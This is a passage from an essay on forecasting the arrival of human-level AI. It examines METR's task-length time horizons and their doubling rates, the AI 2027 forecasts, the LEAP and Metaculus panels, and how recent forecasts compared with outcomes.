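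The formula takes no account of what AI systems can do. The calendar version would give the same probability whether researchers had made no progress since 1956 or had built a machine one step short of AGI. After 70 years of failure by 2026, p = 1/300 gives only a 2.6% chance of AGI in the ten years to 2036, regardless of what language models have learned to do. Davidson meant the result as a starting point for forecasters to adjust using more specific evidence. Cotra's 2020 estimate for 2036 was 15%, about twice his central estimate, and she more than doubled hers in 2022 after considering the kind of evidence his formula leaves out.

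## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete

In 2013, Muehlhauser asked for a measure that improves predictably and that implies human-level AI at a certain value. Neither Davidson nor Cotra had one. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems, came closest to supplying one in March 2025 with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The paper rated tasks by how long skilled people need for them, and found that the length of task AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This measure meets Muehlhauser's first condition better than any earlier one, but it is much more doubtful whether a certain task length would imply human-level AI.

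### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four files, take a person a few seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. Rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster takes about eight hours. A program scores every answer.

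To find out how long the tasks take people, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them. They made more than 800 attempts, lasting 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task that took one person two hours and another eight hours counts as four hours long. METR had no timings for 21 tasks and estimated their lengths.

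In the two sets that contain the longer tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. METR leaves the failures out of the average time, which may make hard tasks look shorter than they are, since the people who gave up might have needed much longer.

Each AI system then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h and β are numbers chosen to fit the system's record. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the *50% time horizon*. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The *80% time horizon* is the task length at which the chance of success is 80%, and in this study it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86, and a system with a 50% horizon of two hours completes 80% of 24-minute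 tasks and about 12% of 20-hour tasks.

The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for the company's o3, from April 2025. The best-fitting doubling time over those six years was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimates that AI should reach an 80% success rate on a task about 14 months after it reaches 50%.

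A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, though people often take it to mean that the AI works for two hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new results. A system with a two-hour horizon can also have well above or below a 50% chance of success on a particular two-hour task. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

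The horizon at very high reliability is mostly guesswork. Ord found that he could explain METR's results by assuming that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task's length, which gives p = 2^(−t/h). For a system with a two-hour 50% horizon, this formula puts the 99% horizon at about 1 minute 45 seconds, while METR's curve, with β at 0.86, puts it at about 35 seconds. METR says it would need many more very short tasks to measure the 99% horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) refits METR's public data and finds that one alternative model predicts success better overall than the standard curve. The choice of curve matters little near 50%, where data are plentiful, but it matters a great deal for jobs that require more than 99% reliability.

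### A faster trend and a scale that ran out

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks to 228 and re-estimated its earlier results. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, so it moves a projected date by a month or two.

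Shortening the doubling time from 207 days to 89 more than halves any wait calculated from the trend, so it matters whether the faster rate will last. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of AI progress, fitting each curve to earlier data and checking how well it predicted later data. Three of the measures, including METR's horizon, had sped up. The best explanation was a separate trend for "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. These models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. The three measures cover mainly programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside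 tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data, too little to rule out a change.

By then METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that measuring a model's horizon requires some tasks the model can do and others it can't. Most tasks in the original set took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, solved some of the hardest. METR estimated its 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein, a METR researcher, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

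Longer tasks are expensive to add to a benchmark because people have to do them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of 50 new tasks that each take 32 hours. Having two people attempt each task would take 3,200 hours, and their pay alone could easily exceed a million dollars.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's next update, came out on 20 November 2026. It included tasks far longer than the old ones, and some that were more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in *The Information* that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, had expected the longest horizon at the end of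 2026 to be about 24 hours, with only a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours.

### From twelve hours to a month or a year

For AI to complete a month of one person's work, which METR counts as 167 hours, the horizon has to grow 13.9-fold from the 12 hours of February 2026 (167/12). That takes about 3.8 doublings (log₂ 13.9). Reaching a work year of 2,000 hours takes about 7.4 doublings from the same starting point.

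| Length of task | Doublings needed | At 89 days each | At 207 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 11 months: January 2027 | 26 months: April 2028 |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 1.8 years: late 2027 | 4.2 years: spring 2030 |

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would reach a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Even the slower rate now gives a date slightly before that range, because recent models are above the old trend.

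The starting point is also uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, so moving from one end to the other shifts every date in the table by almost 11 months at the faster rate and about two years at the slower one. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) said she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, partly because METR had often estimated the lengths of the longest tasks instead of timing people on them.

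If the working week reported in November for GPT-6 Astra means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, the horizon doubled 1.7 times in the seven months between the two releases, or roughly once every four months. That is slower than a doubling every 89 days and much faster than one every 207. At that rate, counting from September 2026, the horizon would reach a work month in about May 2027 and a work year in the summer of 2028. METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, so they may not be quite comparable.

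### Which length would be human level

A forecaster who accepts all of this still has to decide what task length amounts to human-level AI, because nothing on the curve marks that point. In May 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* criticized readers for taking the METR study as confirmation that AGI would come within five years. The study had projected that AI would complete month-long software tasks within that time, and readers had inferred from this that it would also replace most office workers.

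One could set the threshold at the length of the longest tasks that cannot be broken into shorter ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. There may be few jobs with such tasks longer than a month, though running a company or a research programme might include some that last ten years.

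The choice between those two thresholds changes the predicted date by less than four years, for the reason Kurzweil gave about the brain. Ten years is 120 times as long as a month, or 6.9 doublings, which take 1.7 years at the faster rate and 3.9 years at the slower one. This assumes that the trend continues that far and that AI needs only to complete longer tasks of the same kind to reach human level. There are several reasons to doubt the second assumption.

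The first is that METR times people who are new to the work. When METR tried its method on repairs to its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers, who already knew the code, and AI agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted. A 12-hour horizon might therefore mean tasks that take an experienced employee 40 minutes to 2.4 hours. Correcting for this delays the dates in the table by 7 to 12 months at the faster rate, or 16 to 28 months at the slower one.

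The tasks are also less messy than most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that they involve no cooperation with other people, few limits on resources, and little penalty for mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a small sample of its own peers, and concludes that the results are almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Kwa and colleagues had already examined part of this by scoring their tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness". AI did worse on the messier tasks but was improving on them at a similar rate. This answers Witkin only for METR's own tasks, and a program can score even the messiest of those. When METR had people judge the work as a whole instead, AI performance dropped substantially.

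METR found similar exponential trends in fields outside software, but at different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to "range over several orders of magnitude". High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires long enough horizons on all of these tasks. If the shortest horizon is a thousand times shorter than the software horizon, it is ten doublings behind, which would take between about two and a half and six years to make up at the two rates.

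A more serious possibility is that some abilities aren't on this scale at all. In the November update, METR asked AI models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. It also had models score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises. AI may still develop such judgement, but nobody has a trend for it yet to extrapolate.

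### The AI Futures Project's dates

The best-known attempt to use time horizons to predict when advanced AI will arrive comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. It has called METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Its forecasters choose a task length that would be enough to automate the programming in an AI company, rather than one that equals human level, and then estimate how fast AI would improve once it did that work.

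*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario of one possible future. In it, an AI company builds a "superhuman coder" in March 2027, a system that can do all the programming the company's best engineer can do, much faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. Copies of it speed up AI research, and superintelligence follows around the end of the year. Kokotajlo thought 2027 was about the most likely year for this, but his median date for AGI when the scenario came out was 2028, and some of his co-authors had later medians.

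The supporting forecast used two methods to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. In the first, it counted the doublings between METR's 80% horizon, which was then about 15 minutes, and the horizon it assumed a superhuman coder would need. It then added time for making the system fast and cheap enough. In the second, it estimated when AI would reach the top score on a set of machine learning tasks, and added time for each remaining difference between those tasks and real engineering. Both methods allowed for AI speeding up its own development.

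In December 2025 the group replaced this with a new model, which ties the horizon to effective compute, so a slowdown in spending on computers also slows the horizon's growth. The main milestone became the *automated coder*, AI that can take over all the coding of an AI company. The model's median dates were 2031 for the automated coder and 2034 for superintelligence, which the group defines as AI that far surpasses the best people at nearly all cognitive work. These dates were later than the April model's mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it had fully automated coding.

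In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who led the work on the model, shortened their own median timelines for the automated coder by about a year and a half. They had seen METR's results for newer models, and now put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

| Published | Milestone | Date | What the date is |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Event in a scenario |
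| April 2025 | Superintelligence | Around the end of 2027 | Event in a scenario |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | 2031 | Median from the model |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | 2034 | Median from the model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (earlier: late 2029) | Kokotajlo's own median |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 (earlier: early 2032) | Lifland's own median |

After the December model came out, some press reports said that the group had moved its AGI forecast from 2027 to 2034. These reports confused two milestones and two kinds of date. The 2034 date was for superintelligence. The group's nearest equivalent to AGI, AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, comes between the automated coder and superintelligence. The 2027 date came from a scenario and was earlier than its authors' median forecasts. The forecasts moved later during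 2025, but by much less than seven years, and have since moved earlier again. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), by November 2026 Kokotajlo was writing that the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, seemed to be coming in 2027 after all.

### Whether each doubling comes faster than the last

The most disputed assumption in the April 2025 forecast was that, in a large share of its simulations, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. On METR's logarithmic chart, this growth appears as a curve that bends upwards instead of a straight line.

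In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, and made this assumption one of his main targets. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … = 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months

On this curve, the horizon becomes infinite after five years, whatever its starting length. If a superhuman coder is ten doublings away, it arrives in 39 months. If today's horizon were a thousand times shorter, it would be about twenty doublings away and would arrive in 53 months. That difference delays the date by only 14 months, whereas with steady six-month doublings it would delay it by five years. titotal objected that a forecast that depends so little on the measurements mostly reflects the curve the forecasters chose, and that they had given little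 reason for choosing it.

Lifland agreed that the critique had found real faults in the model, and he corrected some of them. But he still thought faster-than-exponential growth was plausible. His main argument was that people can carry out projects of almost any length. If AI ever becomes as good as people at all of them, it will have no finite horizon on METR's scale, whereas a curve that doubles at a constant rate always gives a finite horizon. He also argued that later doublings may be easier, because someone who can manage a one-year project may need few new skills for a two-year project, while going from one minute to two may need several. The December 2025 model still assumed that doublings tend to get easier, but treated the size of the effect as uncertain.

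Lifland's main argument is sound, but it doesn't favour any particular year. The horizon could double at a steady rate for twenty years and shoot up only at the end. The argument supports an early date only if the acceleration begins soon, which has to be judged from the data. METR reports that for models released up to March 2025, a steady exponential fitted much better than a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The speed-up since 2024 looks more like what Lifland expected. But Epoch AI found that a single switch to a faster steady trend explains it best, while some accelerating curves fit nearly as well. A single switch and a continuing acceleration give similar horizons for 2026 but very different ones for 2029.

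### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

All these projections start from a benchmark. In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing how often AI agents succeed at the work its own researchers give them, and in November it extended the data to October. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

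The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, used these figures in November 2026 to argue that the benchmark projections are badly misleading. He calculated that agents reach 80% success on OpenAI's real tasks only for tasks up to about 16 minutes long. This estimate is higher than OpenAI's unadjusted data imply because he allowed for researchers giving agents unclear or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. He got nine minutes for Google, which published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon.

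Naam compared these lengths with what METR's trend would predict. METR had not measured the newest models, so he estimated their 80% horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The horizon had doubled with about every five points gained on that index. The predicted horizon was roughly nine hours at OpenAI, 33 times as long as the real one, and roughly six hours at Google, 41 times as long. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* forecast were more than 100 times too long. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon had grown far more slowly between June and October than either projection implied, so the gap was widening.

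The comparison has several weaknesses. OpenAI estimates how long its own tasks would take a person, and an experienced researcher there is more like METR's maintainers than its contractors. That difference alone could account for a factor of 5 to 18. Naam acknowledges a difference of this kind, of up to tenfold by his estimate, but replies that the gaps he found are much larger. The other figures in the comparison are projections from an index, so an error of ten points in the conversion would change the gap fourfold.

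Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. As agents improve, people may trust them with harder work of the same length, so the success rate can stay level while ability rises. If researchers keep back the tasks they expect an agent to fail, the success rate can instead overstate ability. Somebody also has to decide what counts as success, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

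Naam's choice of 80% matters more than any of these. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two published rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two ranges, shows roughly why.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

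By this calculation, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark. The 80% horizon hardly changed, but it is also far less certain, because it lies well below the length of the two-hour tasks it is calculated from. If agents had completed 48% of the shorter tasks in October instead of 46%, the implied 80% horizon would be 26 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would rise only from 2.2 hours to about 2.6. Naam had data on more task lengths and more months, so his estimate should be steadier. Still, OpenAI's published rates don't support the impression that progress on real work has nearly stopped.

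The low level is harder to dismiss. The working week reported for GPT-6 Astra is about 18 times 2.2 hours. The difference between contractors and maintainers could explain a gap that large only at the very top of the range METR found, so the messiness of real work probably explains some of it. An 80% horizon measured in minutes also matters in practice. If failures are easy to spot, a researcher can try again and still save time with an agent that succeeds only half the time, but otherwise somebody has to check everything the agent does.

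A constant gap delays a projected date without stopping the trend. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 20 months at four months each. If real work lags the benchmark by that much, AI that reaches a one-month horizon on METR's tasks in May 2027 would reach it on real tasks in early 2029. If the gap keeps widening, as Naam believes, the delay grows too, and the length of real tasks AI can complete increases more slowly than the benchmark's doubling time implies. OpenAI's published series covers less than a year, which is too short to distinguish a widening gap from a few months of slow progress.

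## Forecasting panels, and how recent forecasts compared with events

Benchmark trends and records of real work suggest different dates, so forecasters have to judge how much weight to give each. Forecasting panels ask many people to make that judgement and give numerical forecasts, which others can later compare with events.

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to forecast well, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute asks the same people new questions about AI every month and plans to continue until 2028. The panel described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 industry staff, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. Twenty of the industry staff worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters, who have a proven record in forecasting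 tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public also take part. Because LEAP keeps the same panel, whereas AI Impacts invites researchers afresh for each survey, a shift in LEAP's answers is less likely to come from a change in who replied.

### LEAP's date for AGI

In spring 2026 the institute asked the panel about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

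- It outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

Panelists answered between 20 April and 11 May. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

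The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that human-level AI doesn't arrive this century. Including it, the overall chance of arrival by 2050 is 40% (0.8 × 0.5). The overall chance reaches 50% when the chance conditional on arrival this century reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). That is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%), which gives a date of about 2057. This date is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

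LEAP's date is later than the 2042 that AI Impacts' respondents gave for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in December 2024, even though LEAP's definition excludes physical work and so should be easier to meet. Part of the reason may be that LEAP's milestone is not met if the best tenth of professionals still beat AI in even one occupation. AI Impacts also averages whole probability curves, while LEAP reports the median answer. In a footnote to the results, the institute describes its milestone differently, as AI beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work.

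LEAP's panelists changed their forecasts only slightly during a year of fast progress. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the next wave, which took place in May and June, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and regulation, and produced no new date for AGI.

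### Predicting what the panel will think

LEAP asked when panelists will agree that AGI exists, which may differ from when it first exists. The institute asks about agreement because it wants to score the answers, and nobody is likely to test a system in every non-physical occupation. A vote gives a clear result, but panelists might take years to accept that a system qualifies, or might be too easily impressed. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 22% of researchers said that AGI already existed, though by a looser definition.

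An earlier question of this type led to a reporting error. In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. It asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, and the institute's report first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

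titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why the two can differ. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%, well above her own estimate of rapid progress. The institute had actually asked for a share of votes, which isn't a probability at all. A candidate who is likely to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

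It isn't clear which question the panelists thought they were answering, and one superforecaster admitted that he had misread it. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected that even the slow scenario included household robots that could load a dishwasher, so panelists who expected less had no suitable option. The institute corrected its wording but defended asking about the panel's votes, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. It also said the error didn't affect the report's main findings.

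The AGI question is better because forecasters answer it with a probability. But their answers still combine what they believe about AI with what they believe about the panel, and nobody can separate the two afterwards.

Summaries of LEAP have caused other disputes. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argued that the institute's blog post made superforecasters look more "bullish" about AI's ability to forecast than the full report did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the matter, but its complaint is another reason to check a LEAP headline against the question forecasters were asked.

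### Metaculus and the dates that moved back

Metaculus is a website where anyone can register a forecast, and it publishes the median of its users' answers. It opened its two best-known questions about AGI in 2020. Each asks when somebody will announce a single system that meets a list of conditions.

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a text-only Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, while the judges try to expose it |
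| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, and reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten past exams | Average 90% on an exam covering 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each |
| Other abilities | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
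| Median date on 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

Neither list mentions occupations, so a system could meet all the conditions and still be unable to do most jobs. Only the second list requires physical work, and it requires just one kind.

The forecast date for the second question at first moved much earlier. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a web page accompanying a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the date forecast in 2021 as 2049, in 2022 as 2037 and in 2023 as 2033. Sarma and colleagues report that by 2025 Metaculus's dates were within five years, which means about 2030. They also say that the dates were once 50 years away, but don't say when. The date forecast in 2021 was 28 years away, so their figure must come from an earlier forecast or a different calculation.

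By July 2026, Metaculus's forecast date was October 2032, about two years later than in 2025, although AI had beaten most forecasts in between. One reason is that some of the conditions have little to do with how capable AI is. The "weakly general" question requires a system trained on fewer than ten SAT exams, but developers train language models on much of the internet, which contains far more. It also requires the system to pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, which held its last contest in 2019. The question could stay open even if a system had every ability on the list, because nobody had trained and tested one in the required way.

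A forecast date can also move later when AI improves quickly at some tasks but not others. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how expectations cooled during 2025. Many people in the industry had hoped that training models on problems with checkable answers would also make them better at messier work. The models became much better at mathematics and programming, but the wider improvement didn't follow.

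Suppose that at the start of 2025 a forecaster gives this hope a 40% chance of being right. If it is right, she expects AGI in 2028. If it is wrong, she spreads her probability evenly over the years from 2030 to 2049. Her median date is in 2033. A year later she decides that the hope was wrong, but AI has progressed so fast at programming that she now expects the slower route to reach AGI by 2043 instead of 2049. Her median is now the start of 2037, almost four years later than before, even though AI did better than she expected at everything she could measure.

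### Forecasts that have come due

Todd, who had joined LEAP as a forecaster in August 2025, reviewed in October 2026 how accurate forecasts had been over the previous 18 months. Most of the outcomes in this table come from his review. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of programming contest problems.

| What was forecast | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
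|---|---|---|---|
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance | AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025 |
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd, 2025 | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | Todd, 2025 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
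| Share of work tasks assisted by AI at the end of 2025 | Most LEAP forecasters, 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | $38 billion | About $65 billion at Anthropic |
| AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025 | Elon Musk, December 2024 | "Increasingly likely" | Did not happen |

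The superforecasters' 2.3% was a bad forecast, though a single case can't show how bad. Events that a forecaster with perfect judgement gives a 2.3% chance still happen about once in 43 times, and critics tend to quote those cases. The other rows matter more because nearly all the errors are in the same direction. On FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd's forecasts were higher than those of most other panelists, so the typical LEAP forecast missed by even more.

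Two of these comparisons need care. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of its problems, so the September score is not from quite the same test that panelists had in mind. The correction can't explain the whole forecasting error, because AI had already passed Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 a year early, before the correction. The result for the 80% horizon came from Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart three days before LEAP's survey closed. The result had not passed the experts' median, but it had covered most of the expected rise from 1.5 hours with more than seven months to go.

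LEAP also asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median date was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. If the working week reported in November for GPT-6 Astra means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, as in METR's original study, then the 80% horizon is already about 7 to 10 hours. AI may therefore have reached eight hours in 2026, a few months after the experts made their forecast and four years before their median date.

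Much of this scoring comes from people judging their own forecasts. Todd found that three of his LEAP forecasts fell within the ranges he had given and two were much too slow. He also concluded that his forecasts were better than most. His verdict is easier to trust because he published his numbers and admitted giving only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027, although he chose which forecasts to discuss.

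Kokotajlo and his co-authors also graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*. They estimate that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Todd cites this estimate and considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 70 to 90% of that pace, it would arrive 26 to 33 months after publication, between about June and the end of 2027.

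That calculation assumes one ratio applies to the whole scenario, but the scenario's first 18 months mostly continue existing trends. The more contentious part, in which AI greatly speeds up AI research, comes later. A good grade so far shows that the forecast of fast progress in 2025 and 2026 was right, but it is much weaker evidence about the forecasts for the end of 2027.

### Errors in the other direction

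The leaders of AI companies have mostly been too optimistic. Musk's forecast for 2025 is the clearest miss. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. This wasn't true of software in general by that September, though in October he said it was true within Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. This was his own assessment, and the claim was narrower than the one most people had understood him to make in March.

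Todd thinks that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they predict for six months ahead happens in six to 18 months. At most, that makes a six-month forecast a year late, but a longer forecast that also took three times as long as predicted would be late by many more years. In January 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things "by 2026 or 2027". The end of 2027 was then three years away, so if it took three times as long, this would happen around the start of 2034.

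The dates other leaders predicted haven't arrived yet. In January 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind estimated that AI with all human cognitive abilities was five to ten years away, and thought the lower end possible. Like their staff, these leaders see new systems early but also profit from high expectations.

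Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and that there hasn't been one. This was the safer prediction, because a large economy seldom departs far from its trend within 18 months. Many forecasters still expect little change. *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* (Swedroe, 2026) describes a survey of about 560 people, including economists, AI company staff and superforecasters, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Of the economists, 61% expected moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, yet the experts' median forecast for GDP growth was 2.5% a year, close to the historical trend.

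The economic forecasts are evidence that a high benchmark score doesn't mean AI can already do the corresponding jobs. The errors about benchmarks still matter, though, because AI could become far more capable some years before firms reorganise around it.

### Whether the same bias affects the date of human-level AI

Most of the benchmark forecasts were too low, but this does not necessarily mean that the experts' date of 2050 for AGI is too late.

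The reasons behind the errors support this inference. Todd attributed his own errors partly to expecting AI's faster progress since 2024 to slow partway back to the older trend, which it didn't. He had also thought of scores in percentage points. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so someone who sees the first as a gain of only two points will expect too little next time. Neither habit is specific to mathematics or programming, so a forecaster who has them will probably predict too late a date for human-level AI as well. The underestimates of revenue and of AI use at work also suggest that the problem isn't limited to tests.

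There are also good reasons to resist it. People write forecasting questions about benchmarks because benchmarks are easy to score, which also lets developers train AI on similar problems. The questions therefore concentrate on work where AI was likely to improve fastest. The errors about the olympiad medal, FrontierMath and open problems in mathematics all came from underestimating AI's strength in mathematics, so they are closer to one surprise than three. The panelists who gave 2050 answered in spring 2026, when they could already take most of these surprises into account.

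The short scoring period also favours optimists. Progress was fast over those 18 months, so the forecasters who predicted the most progress look most accurate, whether or not they had good reasons. A forecast that human-level AI will arrive in 2050 can't be proved right for decades, so the comparison leaves it out.

Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can have a track record at predicting AGI, because it hasn't arrived, and that people who are accurate about precise questions a year ahead may be inaccurate about vague ones decades ahead. There is no evidence about whether AI researchers' knowledge of the subject matters more here than superforecasters' skill at forecasting. In support, the review cites Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with other forecasters, which relied on a misread spreadsheet, but the lack of any resolved forecast is enough to support the argument.

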